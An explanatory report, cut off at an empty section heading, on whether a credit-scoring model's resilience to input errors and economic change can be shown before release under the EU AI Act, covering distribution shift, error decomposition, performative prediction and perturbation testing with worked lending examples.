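# Whether an AI system's resilience to errors, inconsistencies and economic change can be predicted before deployment

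## What resilience means for an AI system and why it is tested before release

A credit-scoring model is a computer program that uses facts such as income, existing debts and missed payments to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to default, meaning to stop repaying. Lenders build these models from records of past loans, whose outcomes they know, and use the estimates to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate.

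Suppose a lender has built such a model from loan records covering six years of growth and low unemployment. It is about to use the model on five-year loans, and a recession in that time is quite possible, so it wants to know now how the model would perform in one. The records include borrowers who lost their jobs, but they lost them one at a time, while other employers were hiring. Nothing in the records resembles a year when half a town's employers lay people off together.

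If the lender waits to see how the model performs in use, a default may take a year or more to show up, and by then the lender will have made thousands more loans based on the same scores. Applicants whom the model wrongly rejects also lose out, and the lender's records don't show these mistakes because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, requires evidence before release. It classes credit scoring as high-risk, the category of uses with the strictest requirements short of a ban. The requirements apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. One of them is robustness, the degree to which a system keeps its performance when its inputs or surroundings differ from those its developers built it on.

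### How a lender measures a scoring model

The loans the lender uses to build the model are the model's training data. The Act defines training data, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page, as data "used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". A parameter here is a number inside the model, such as how much each missed payment adds to the estimated risk. Fitting means adjusting those numbers until the model's estimates match what past borrowers did as closely as possible.

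Good agreement with the training data is weak evidence that a model will predict well, because fitting can pick up coincidences. If four borrowers from one street happened to default, a flexible model might rate everyone on that street as risky. So the lender sets aside some loans, say 20,000 out of 100,000, fits the model to the rest, and then compares its estimates for the 20,000 with their real outcomes. This held-out test gives a fair estimate of how the model will do on more loans of the same kind. The estimate may not hold in worse years, because the 20,000 loans come from the same six good years as the other 80,000.

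Discrimination is how well the model ranks riskier borrowers above safer ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose two borrowers defaulted, with estimated risks of 30% and 10%, and three repaid, with estimates of 12%, 5% and 2%. That makes six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The model ranks every pair correctly except 10% against 12%, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

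Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the rates that occur. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% risk of default, about 40 of them should default. If 80 do, the model is badly calibrated for that group, however well it ranks borrowers by risk.

A bad year can damage either of these without damaging the other. The table below shows an invented example of 2,000 loans, half of which the model rates at a 2% risk and half at 6%.

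| | Defaults among the 1,000 loans at 2% | Defaults among the 1,000 loans at 6% | All defaults | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 20 | 60 | 80 | 0.63 |
| Recession that doubles every borrower's risk | 40 | 120 | 160 | 0.64 |
| Recession that falls mainly on the "safe" group | 80 | 80 | 160 | 0.50 |

Both recessions produce 160 defaults where the model predicted 80. In the one that doubles every risk, the ranking still holds (the AUC rises slightly), and the lender could correct the model by doubling each estimate. In the other, the safe group might consist of hotel and airline staff with clean credit records who all lose their jobs at the same time. The model's ranking is then worthless, and rescaling the estimates can't restore it. A lender that had accepted only the safe group would see 20 defaults in the good year, 40 in the first recession and 80 in the second.

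A held-out test on loans from the good years would give results like those in the top row, regardless of which recession followed. A larger test set would only make those results more precise.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), warns in its guide to robustness that the AUC may be inadequate where one outcome is much rarer than the other, as loan default usually is. In the good year in the table, for example, 940 of the 1,000 borrowers in the riskier group repay, which is hard to guess from an AUC of 0.63.

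### The wording of Article 15

Article 15 of the Act, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets the rules on robustness. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" arising "within the system or the environment in which the system operates", particularly those that come from "interaction with natural persons or other systems". For example, an applicant might type a yearly income into the box for monthly income, or a credit bureau might change its code for "no record" from a blank to a zero without telling the lender.

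The paragraph mentions the system and its environment, but not the economy or any change in the world that leaves the data correct. Paragraph 1 is broader and vaguer. It requires systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

On a narrow reading of paragraph 4, a recession is not an error, fault or inconsistency. Those words describe something that has gone wrong in the machinery or the data, whereas in a recession every field on every application form may be accurate. The paragraph's remedies also support this reading, since they include technical redundancy, such as backups. A second copy of a scoring model helps when a server fails, but not when unemployment doubles, because both copies will be wrong about the same people. AESIA's non-binding guide divides the article along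 roughly these lines, connecting paragraph 4 with resistance to errors and failures, and paragraph 1 with the danger that a system's performance degrades once it is in operation.

The broad reading starts from the word "environment", which in ordinary usage could well include the labour market. It has some support in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which guide interpretation but create no duties themselves. *Recital 75*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds "unexpected situations" to the list of errors, faults and inconsistencies. It also suggests mechanisms that let a system stop safely when it operates "outside certain predetermined boundaries". A lender could define such a boundary by the unemployment rate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), who connect the article clause by clause with machine learning terms, match its robustness requirement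 to noise in the data and shifts in the data. Such shifts would include at least some of the effects of a recession. AESIA does not keep very strictly to its own division. Its account of models that degrade because their environment has changed is in the chapter on paragraph 4, in the part about systems that continue to learn.

In draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents, the European Commission (2025) counts it as a malfunction when a system fails to maintain the performance its provider has documented, and gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example. By that definition, a scoring model whose accuracy fell below the documented level in a recession would be malfunctioning, even if none of its components had failed. But the guidelines are a draft and concern a different duty, so they probably shouldn't carry much weight in interpreting Article 15.

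The choice between the readings affects how much a provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must do. "As resilient as possible" seems to mean the best that is technically achievable. "Appropriate" leaves room to weigh costs, and the recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Nolte and colleagues note this mismatch between the two paragraphs. They also point out that the Act doesn't define "consistent" or "lifecycle". Both gaps are awkward for a lender. Consistent performance might mean an AUC that stays within a band every year, or one that averages out over a boom and a slump. If the lender replaces its model every two years, a given model's lifecycle may never include a recession.

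The Commission has not settled the matter. Its draft guidance of May 2026 covered only which systems count as high-risk and left compliance for later (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026).

The broad reading seems more natural in light of the recital, although a recital can do little to extend an article's meaning. The choice of reading may matter less to a provider in practice than it does in law. Even if paragraph 4 covers only errors in the narrow sense, paragraph 1 still applies, and so does a duty of disclosure. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must describe "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect the expected accuracy and robustness. Lenders can foresee that there will be another recession, even though they can't foresee its date. On either reading, a provider therefore needs to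 write something about recessions and have some evidence to support it.

### Bad inputs and a changed world

The legal dispute stems from an ambiguity in the word "robustness", which can mean either that a system copes with bad inputs or that it stays correct when the world changes.

Suppose a loan applicant earns €3,000 a month but the form lists €30,000. The error doesn't change the applicant's risk, so the right output is still the score for the correct form. Anyone with a stock of old applications can therefore introduce errors into them and measure how far the scores move. In a recession, the form is correct and the model gives the applicant the same score as last year, but people with the same details now default more often. Nobody can look up the right score, because the outcomes needed to determine it haven't happened yet.

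A model's output should ideally stay the same when someone mistypes a form, but it should change in a recession. A model whose scores hardly ever change would therefore do very well in a test of typing errors and still be wrong about thousands of people in a recession.

AESIA's guide illustrates the difference with the example of a system that helps police spot false crime reports. To check the system's stability, the provider randomly changes 5% of the words in known reports and studies how the output responds, all of which it can do before release. The provider also assumes that the reports will change over the years. It adapts the training as far as it can, then relies on police officers to record the correct answer whenever the system makes a mistake, so that a later version can learn from it. Most of this plan for handling change only takes effect after release.

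In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) analyse robustness more generally. They discuss a technical report on neural networks from the international standards bodies, which describes robustness as the ability to keep up performance "under any circumstances". No system is robust in that literal sense. Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that a claim about it is meaningful only if it specifies which aspect of performance must hold steady (robustness *of what*) and which disturbances the system must withstand (robustness *to what*). The claim also needs a baseline under normal conditions and a limit on how far performance may fall below it, which should be tighter where mistakes do more harm.

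They illustrate this with two studies of image classifiers for medical diagnosis. In one, researchers tested a system for detecting kidney cancer in tissue slides against deliberate manipulation of the images. In the other, researchers trained a system to detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams compared the AUC before and after the disturbance, so the "of what" was the same, but the "to what" was entirely different. A good result in either study would therefore be no evidence of resilience to the other disturbance.

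For the lender, "of what" might be the AUC or the calibration, and the table above shows why it has to choose one or report both. "To what" might be missing incomes, a new kind of applicant, or a recession. The lender could claim that the AUC falls by no more than 0.03 when 5% of the income fields are blank, or that it falls by no more than 0.03 when unemployment doubles. Both claims are precise enough to be true or false, but the lender can check the first in an afternoon and has no data to check the second.

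Tamponi and colleagues describe the "to what" part of the scheme mainly in terms of changes to a system's inputs. In a recession, however, the inputs may look normal while their relationship to default has changed. The phrase can be extended to cover this, but a provider who listed possible input disturbances and tested each one could still miss the change.

### Showing it before release

A provider has to present its evidence at the conformity assessment. The *Artificial intelligence* page of the law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as the process by which a manufacturer shows that a product "meets specified requirements before it is placed on the market". For a high-risk system, the requirements include those of Article 15.

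The article contains no metrics or thresholds, so much depends on harmonised standards. These are European technical standards. Once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that providers who follow it meet the legal requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Providers may choose another route, but then they must demonstrate compliance themselves. Work on a separate European standard for robustness began only in August 2026, according to the project page for the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, Germany's standards body.

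The people who write that standard will in effect decide what systems must be robust to. If they list missing and mistyped inputs but leave out economic change, few providers will have a reason to go further, and the narrow reading of paragraph 4 may prevail in practice without a court ever considering it. If they include economic change, they will need to name a test for it that a lender with six good years of data can carry out.

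## How changing conditions alter a model's errors

A lender with records from only good years can't measure how well its model will perform in a recession, but it can work out which problems would show up in incoming applications and which would stay hidden until borrowers default. Whether a problem shows up early depends on what changes between the old loans and the new ones.

### Kinds of shift

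Write X for everything the form records about an applicant, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. P(X, Y) is the share of applicants with each combination of form and outcome. It splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes the mix of applicants. P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome given the form, describes how an applicant's features relate to default. A distribution shift is any difference in P(X, Y) between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use.

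*Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks handle data that change over time, sorts these shifts into three kinds. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, more self-employed people might apply for loans, but each is as risky as a similar applicant was before. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so identical applications now lead to different outcomes. In a label shift, the overall default rate, P(Y), changes.

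These categories overlap, because almost any covariate or concept shift also changes the overall default rate. Statisticians therefore often define label shift more strictly, as a change in P(Y) without a change in P(X | Y). There are then more defaulters than before, but their mix of jobs, incomes and debts is the same. Bayes' rule implies that such a shift multiplies the odds of default by the same factor for every kind of applicant. The model therefore still ranks applicants correctly relative to one another, to the extent that it did before, and applying one correction factor to the odds corrects all its probabilities. Few recessions are likely to be that uniform, since they hit some industries much harder than others.

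### Splitting the change in error

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split a change in average error into a covariate part and a concept part. The derivation is short. Choose a measure of error for a single loan, such as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Let Z₀(x) be the average error on applicants with form x under the old conditions, and Z₁(x) the average error on them under the new ones. Write E₀ for an average over the old mix of applicants and E₁ for an average over the new mix. The average error then goes from E₀(Z₀) to E₁(Z₁). Adding and subtracting E₁(Z₀), the old errors averaged over the new mix, gives

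E₁(Z₁) − E₀(Z₀) = (E₁(Z₀) − E₀(Z₀)) + E₁(Z₁ − Z₀)

The difference E₁(Z₀) − E₀(Z₀) is the effect of the new mix of applicants, and E₁(Z₁ − Z₀) is the effect of changed outcomes among applicants with the same form.

A lender can estimate the effect of the new mix (the covariate part) almost at once, because it can get Z₀ from the old loans and the mix from the new forms. It can't estimate the effect of changed outcomes until it knows who defaulted, because that effect depends on Z₁. The lender can therefore estimate only the covariate part from new data without outcomes (unlabelled data).

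In this example, a lender has applicants who are 80% salaried and 20% self-employed. Salaried borrowers default at 2% and self-employed ones at 6%, and the model predicts exactly these rates. The table shows what happens if the mix moves to 60% salaried and 40% self-employed, and if the default rates then rise to 5% and 18%, respectively.

| | Original conditions | New mix | New mix and new rates |
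|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults | 2.8% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Actual defaults | 2.8% | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Average squared error | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.094 |

When only the mix of borrowers changes, the model's predicted default rates stay correct. Its average error still rises, because it is harder to predict which self-employed borrowers will default. A rise in average error therefore does not prove that a model has gone wrong. When default rates change too, 102 of every 1,000 borrowers default, but the model predicts 36. The self-employed remain the riskier group, so the model's ranking still holds, and the AUC even rises.

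The application forms are identical in the last two columns, so any calculation that uses only the forms gives the same answer for both and must be wrong for at least one. Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data therefore have to make an assumption about the link.

Squared error rises by about 0.067 in total, of which the new mix accounts for 0.007 and the changed outcomes for 0.060. Most of that 0.060 comes from greater uncertainty in the outcomes themselves. Even a model that knew the new rates would have an error of 0.088, because an 18% risk leaves more uncertainty than a 6% risk. The old model's wrong probabilities add only 0.006, even though its forecast is too low by almost a factor of three, which is a good reason to report calibration separately.

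The split also depends on which change is counted first. If the error rates are changed before the mix of applicants, the mix accounts for about a third of the rise instead of a ninth, because the extra self-employed applicants are counted at the higher rates. Both orders are valid, but the lender can calculate the effect of the mix in advance only by using the old error rates.

Both versions assume that the old loans include applicants like the new ones. If delivery riders start to apply and the lender has never lent to one, it has no Z₀ for them. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) therefore compare outcomes only where the two populations overlap. They train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then build a shared population by giving the most weight to cases the classifier can't place with confidence. The total change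 in error then has three parts: the change from the old population to the shared one under the old link, the change from the old link to the new one within the shared population, and the change from the shared population to the new one under the new link.

They apply this to a model that predicts employment from census data. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. If the loss came mostly from a change in the link between demographics and employment, people with the same demographics would have different chances of having a job in the two states, and better predictions would need new data or new features. If it came mostly from the final step, the model would be making more errors on kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia. But measuring that final part requires employment outcomes from Maryland, so even when only the mix of people changes,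 the effect on accuracy can be only partly measured before deployment.

Average accuracy can also hide poor performance in a subgroup. Singh and colleagues give the example of a readmission model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, yet the model could perform far worse for one group of patients. They therefore test for covariate and concept effects within subgroups above a minimum size, which an expert chooses.

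### A ceiling on the new error

Even if a lender can't calculate its future error, it might hope for an upper limit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for models that give yes-or-no answers. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it is

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

d measures how different the old and new applicants are, based on how often models in the family the lender is choosing from disagree about them. Any two models in the family disagree about some fraction of old applicants and some fraction of new ones, and d is twice the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs of models. The lender can estimate d from application forms alone, because checking whether two models disagree about an applicant doesn't require knowing the outcome. λ is the lowest total error, on old applicants plus new ones, that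 any single model in the family achieves.

The proof compares the lender's model with that best joint model, h*. The lender's model can be wrong about a new applicant only if h* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so its error rate on new applicants is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree on them. That disagreement rate is at most the disagreement rate on old applicants plus ½d. The disagreement rate on old applicants is at most the sum of the two models' error rates on those applicants. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s error rates on old and new applicants.

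In the two-group example, every default rate is far below 50%, so the best yes-or-no rule is to predict that everybody repays, and its error equals the default rate. The old error is 2.8%, and ½d is 20% because the share of self-employed applicants moves by 20 points. If the default rates stay the same, λ is 2.8% + 3.6% = 6.4% and the ceiling is 29.2%, against a true error of 3.6%. If they rise, λ is 13.0% and the ceiling is 35.8%, against a true error of 10.2%. Both ceilings are too high to be very useful. The lender can measure the same 22.8% of each beforehand, so they differ only in λ. To find λ, the lender needs the new outcomes, and once it has those it can measure its new error directly and doesn't need a bound.

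Ben-David and colleagues are most interested in cases where λ is small, meaning that a single model could make few errors both before and after conditions change. Assuming this is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter that moves from one user to another, since people mostly agree on what spam is. For a lender facing a recession, it comes close to assuming what the lender needs to find out, which is whether a model can stay accurate when the economy changes.

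*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without outcomes for the new cases, no method can guarantee success by assuming covariate shift and either that the old and new cases are a similar mix or that some model would do well on both sets. In one example, all the old cases lie at odd-numbered points along a line and have outcome 0, while all the new cases lie at the even-numbered points in between and have outcome 1. A simple model can barely distinguish the two sets. No point occurs in both, so no point has changed its outcome, and the example counts as pure covariate shift. Yet a model that is perfect on the old cases is wrong about almost every new one.

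Although the example is contrived, the same difficulty is common in practice. Loan forms have so many fields that exact repeats are rare, which makes it hard to check that the link is the same. The paper also examines reweighting, a common remedy for covariate shift that gives more weight to old cases resembling the new ones. Reweighting can help a great deal in one task and do serious harm in another, and the data available at the time may not show which to expect.

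### Models that tie on the held-out test

The lender also has to choose among models, and the held-out test may not be enough to decide between them. The same training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on that test but behave differently once conditions change, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

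Suppose that in the six good years every self-employed applicant came through a broker and every salaried one through a branch. Model A scores applicants by employment type and model B by channel. They give identical scores to every past applicant, so no test on past loans can tell them apart. Then the lender opens its branches to the self-employed, and half of them apply there. With the 60/40 mix of salaried and self-employed borrowers and the old default rates, 36 borrowers in 1,000 default. Model A predicts 36, but model B predicts 28 because it gives 200 self-employed branch customers a default risk of 2% instead of 6%.

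A developer could notice the danger by inventing an application from a self-employed person at a branch and seeing that the models disagree. The developer couldn't tell from the old records which model to trust.

For model A, this event is a covariate shift, because employment predicts default as well as before. For model B, it is a concept shift, because branch customers now default at 3% instead of 2%. The type of shift therefore depends on which features a model uses.

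### How often the link itself changes

The same reasoning shows how a concept shift can come from a feature that the form leaves out. Suppose a tenth of the lender's borrowers work in fragile industries, which the form doesn't record. Salaried borrowers default at 1% in stable industries and 11% in fragile ones, averaging 2%. For the self-employed, the rates are 2% and 42%, averaging 6%. If the fragile share rises from 10% to 40%, the averages become 5% and 18%. This is the concept shift from the table above, caused entirely by a change in the mix of an unrecorded variable.

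Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, suspect that missing features of this kind explain their findings in tabular data (rows and columns, such as loan records). Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained models on data from one place or year, tested them on data from another, and used Cai and colleagues' method to split the loss of accuracy by cause. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of places or years. Concept shift was the main cause in 80% of these pairs according to the paper's introduction, but 87.2% according to its results section. The table gives the paper's detailed examples. Its last column shows how closely accuracy on the old data tracks accuracy on the new data across thousands of versions of 22 algorithms, where 1 is a perfect linear fit.

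| Prediction task and change | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | Fit between old and new accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
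| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Where concept shift dominates, held-out scores are only weakly related to performance in new conditions, so they are a poor basis for choosing a model for those conditions. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), however, suggests that gains on the old data do carry over. The two results may be compatible if the shifts in TableShift are milder or involve more change in the mix of cases, since WhyShift also finds a strong relationship in such conditions.

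Later work supports the main finding. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), a version of the WhyShift study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and concept shift is still the most common kind. Algorithms designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones, and details such as the type of model mattered more than the robust method's own settings. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places, also attributes concept shift to missing variables and hidden influences, in which case the old data may contain little information about the new conditions.

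This evidence has a large gap for credit scoring, because none of the WhyShift datasets contains loans and nearly all the comparisons are between places. The table's one comparison between years shows mostly covariate shift, and both years fall in the recovery after the 2008 financial crisis. The results strongly support the claim that tabular models are vulnerable to concept shift in general, but they are weak evidence of how much concept shift a recession would cause. Records from past recessions provide more direct evidence of that.

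### Changes that the lender causes

Sometimes the organisation that uses the model causes the shift. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online retailer whose model predicted which new customers would stop buying. It takes a year to see whether a customer has left, so researchers building the model in September 2013 could train it only on people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012, the retailer launched its first "buy one, get two free" offer. Its discounts had previously been 20% or less.

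The customers who arrived after this were different. Large discounts by email, one of the model's most important features, had been associated with a higher chance of leaving but were now associated with a lower one. The AUC of one model fell from 0.729 to 0.676, and that of another from 0.736 to 0.686. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, each model lost slightly more than a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

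Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. The same problem arises when a lender changes its own policies. While it charges steep late fees, a late payment is a strong sign of financial trouble. If it then abolishes the fees, some borrowers with plenty of money will start paying late, and a late payment will become a weaker sign of trouble. The lender can't work out how much weaker from records of the years with fees.

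The lender's decisions also determine which outcomes it sees, since rejected applicants never get a loan to repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), on training and evaluating credit models, explains when this matters most. Outcomes are missing at random if, among applicants with identical application forms, the chance of acceptance is unrelated to whether they would repay. The lender can then use accepted applicants to stand in for rejected ones with identical forms, but it still learns nothing about the kinds of applicant it always rejects. Outcomes are missing not at random if the lender also used information that the model lacks. For example, a loan officer might reject someone with a good score because of a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt.

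Suppose 200 self-employed people apply for loans with nearly identical forms. An experienced officer declines half of them for reasons that are never entered in the database. The 100 she accepts default at 6%, and the other 100 would have defaulted at 14%. The recorded default rate for this form is therefore 6%. If the lender replaces her with a model that accepts all 200, the default rate is 10%. This is a concept shift relative to the training data, and it happens on the day of release even though the economy hasn't changed. The held-out test can't detect it, because the test data also consists of loans that the officer approved.

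Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, methods for estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), when outcomes are missing not at random, these methods depend entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether they fit. A lender willing to pay for the extra defaults could collect real outcomes by accepting a random sample of applicants it would normally reject.

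### Predictions that change outcomes

A credit score can also affect whether the borrower repays. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that rates an applicant as risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative, and they examine what happens when the model is retrained on recent data, the usual response to the resulting shift.

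"Performative Prediction" calls a model performatively stable if it has the lowest possible error on the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. The two can differ, as in the paper's example of a coin toss whose outcome depends on a feature with strength μ and on the model's prediction with strength ε. The stable value of the model's one parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are about 0.22 and 0.25. The optimal model makes more extreme predictions because they push the outcomes towards certainty, which makes them easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to predictive error, so an optimal lending model might well be bad for borrowers.

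Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses retraining with a simple formula. In a version for credit, a group's actual default rate is s + βp, where p is the rate the model predicts for the group, s is the part of the risk that doesn't depend on the model, and β is the strength of the feedback. If s is 4%, β is 0.5 and the first prediction is 4%, the actual rate is 6%, so the retrained model predicts 6%. The next actual rate is 7%, then 7.5%, and the sequence approaches 8%, which is s/(1 − β). At that point the model is perfectly calibrated and an accuracy test would reveal no error, although half of the defaults result from the lender's own pricing.

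With β = 1, every round of retraining adds another 4 points and no stable rate exists. With β above 1, the steps get larger each time. β can also be negative, for instance if a bad score led the lender to offer help with budgeting. Predictions then swing above and below the stable rate, and the swings shrink if β is above −1 and grow if it is below. In this formula, retraining settles from any starting point only if β lies between −1 and 1.

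Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes in the model change the population little enough. Strong convexity means that the function's upward curvature never falls below some fixed minimum, whatever the model's parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner specify in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) that the population's sensitivity to the model must be less than the ratio of strong convexity to smoothness, which is roughly the least curvature divided by the most. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) loosens the requirement by allowing a probability distribution over models to be stable, where the earlier definition allowed only a single model.

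Hardt shows that a lender could also counter strong feedback by adding a penalty of size δ on large predictions. Retraining then settles whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, but the predictions are no longer calibrated. With s at 4%, β at 1.2 and a penalty of 1, the prediction settles at 5%, but a group with that prediction defaults at 4% + 1.2 × 5% = 10%. If the feedback is equally strong for everyone, the penalised model still orders groups by their underlying risk, so it may be adequate for ranking them. A lender that sets interest rates by the predicted probabilities would need to correct them.

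A lender that made its old loans without using the model's scores can't measure β from them, but it can do so after release by retraining the model. In the example that settles at 8%, the predictions go from 4% to 6% to 7%. The second step is half the size of the first, so β is 0.5. Hardt proves that two rounds are enough to calculate the stable point this way if nothing else changes meanwhile.

A recession breaks that condition. If s rises from 4% to 6% after the first round, the predictions go from 4% to 6% to 9%. β is still 0.5, and the predictions would settle at 12% if s stayed at 6%, but the ratio of the steps is now 1.5, which looks like runaway feedback. If conditions keep changing and feedback is weak, the first model's influence still gradually fades with retraining, but the models needn't converge on a single one. In a regular cycle of booms and slumps, the models end up repeating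 a cycle too, each fitted to the conditions of the round before.

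## Testing a system with faulty and inconsistent inputs

In a perturbation test, a lender takes loans whose outcomes it already knows, adds errors, such as typing mistakes, to the application forms, and scores them again. The errors don't change who repaid, so the lender can compare the new scores with the real outcomes. It can't add a recession to its old records in the same way.

### A test on a credit file

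The lender first lists the faults it expects. In a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks (models made of many simple calculations arranged in layers), the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) ask developers to describe each disturbance's type, variability and intensity and to justify their choices. A list for a credit file might look like this.

| Fault | How to inject it into an old file | What to vary |
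|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Delete the income | Share of files, and whose files |
| Wrong unit | Divide the yearly income by 12 | Share of files |
| Stale feed | Replace the credit bureau's record with an earlier one | Age of the record |
| Duplicate record | Enter one debt twice | Size of the debt |
| Contradictory record | Change the job status to "unemployed" but leave the salary | Which fields disagree |
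| Typing error | Swap two neighbouring digits or add a zero | Number of errors per form |

The tester next chooses the size and frequency of each fault. A lender could check 500 recent forms against payslips, and if 10 of them gave a monthly income, it would test that fault at 2% and also at several times that rate. It then sets a tolerance, the largest drop in performance it will accept. The draft requires developers to set this tolerance before the assessment. Otherwise a lender could see the drop first and then decide it was acceptable.

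This example reuses the 2,000 loans from the good year, with a model that rates applicants by income alone. It gives a 2% risk to the 1,000 applicants who earn at least €30,000 a year and a 6% risk to the 1,000 who earn less. In the higher-income group 20 default, and in the lower-income group 60 do, which gives an AUC of 0.630. The lender will tolerate a fall in AUC of up to 0.02.

In the first test, it converts 10% of the incomes in each group to monthly figures. An applicant on €36,000 now appears to earn €3,000 and moves to the 6% group. In the second test, it deletes 10% of the incomes. The lender's software fills each gap with a typical income of €32,000, so everyone with a blank field gets a 2% rating. The third test includes both faults, but on different forms.

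| | No faults | 10% monthly | 10% missing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans rated 2% (defaults) | 1,000 (20) | 900 (18) | 1,100 (26) | 1,000 (24) |
| Loans rated 6% (defaults) | 1,000 (60) | 1,100 (62) | 900 (54) | 1,000 (56) |
| Predicted defaults | 80 | 84 | 76 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.630 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.604 |
| Fall in AUC | | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

Each fault alone stays within the tolerance, but the two together exceed it. ISO/IEC's draft requires developers to test disturbances separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations, and the example shows why they need both kinds of test. In the last column, the model predicts exactly the right number of defaults because one fault moves people into the risky group and the other moves people out. A lender that tested only the combination and checked only the total would therefore find nothing wrong.

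The two single faults reduce the AUC equally but do different kinds of harm. If the lender accepts only applicants rated at 2%, the monthly incomes make it turn away 100 people, 98 of whom would have repaid. The blank fields make it accept 100 people whose risk is three times their rating. A lender that cares about the difference needs a tolerance for each kind of mistake as well as for the AUC.

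The figures in the table are averages. The safe group contains only 20 defaulters, so the result of any one run depends on which of them the damage affects. For the monthly incomes, the fall in AUC would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.009, enough to turn a pass into a failure. The lender should repeat the injection many times, with a new random selection each time.

Random selection also assumes that people who leave a field blank are like those who fill it in. Suppose instead that 12 of the 100 low earners with blank incomes default, rather than 6, perhaps because people with unstable earnings find the question hard to answer. The total number of defaults is still 80, but the AUC falls by 0.052, four times as much as in the random test. The lender can check for this only if its old files include forms with blank incomes, which they won't if it has always sent such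 forms back for completion.

A developer can also run the test without outcomes by counting how often an injected fault changes the output when it shouldn't, which ISO/IEC's draft calls a targeted assessment. When the lender converted 200 incomes to monthly figures, 100 of those applicants changed group, a failure rate of 50%. This test works on last week's applications, long before anyone has defaulted, but it doesn't measure how much the changes matter.

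AESIA sets out a similar procedure in six steps, from choosing objectives to deciding whether the system is robust enough. If the system falls short, the provider changes the system, the data or the experiments and repeats the process until it reaches its goal. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it weakens the final result as evidence of robustness, because repeated tests on the same damaged files may produce a model that is good only at handling those files. The provider could guard against this by setting some files aside for a single final test.

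### Samples, trials and proofs

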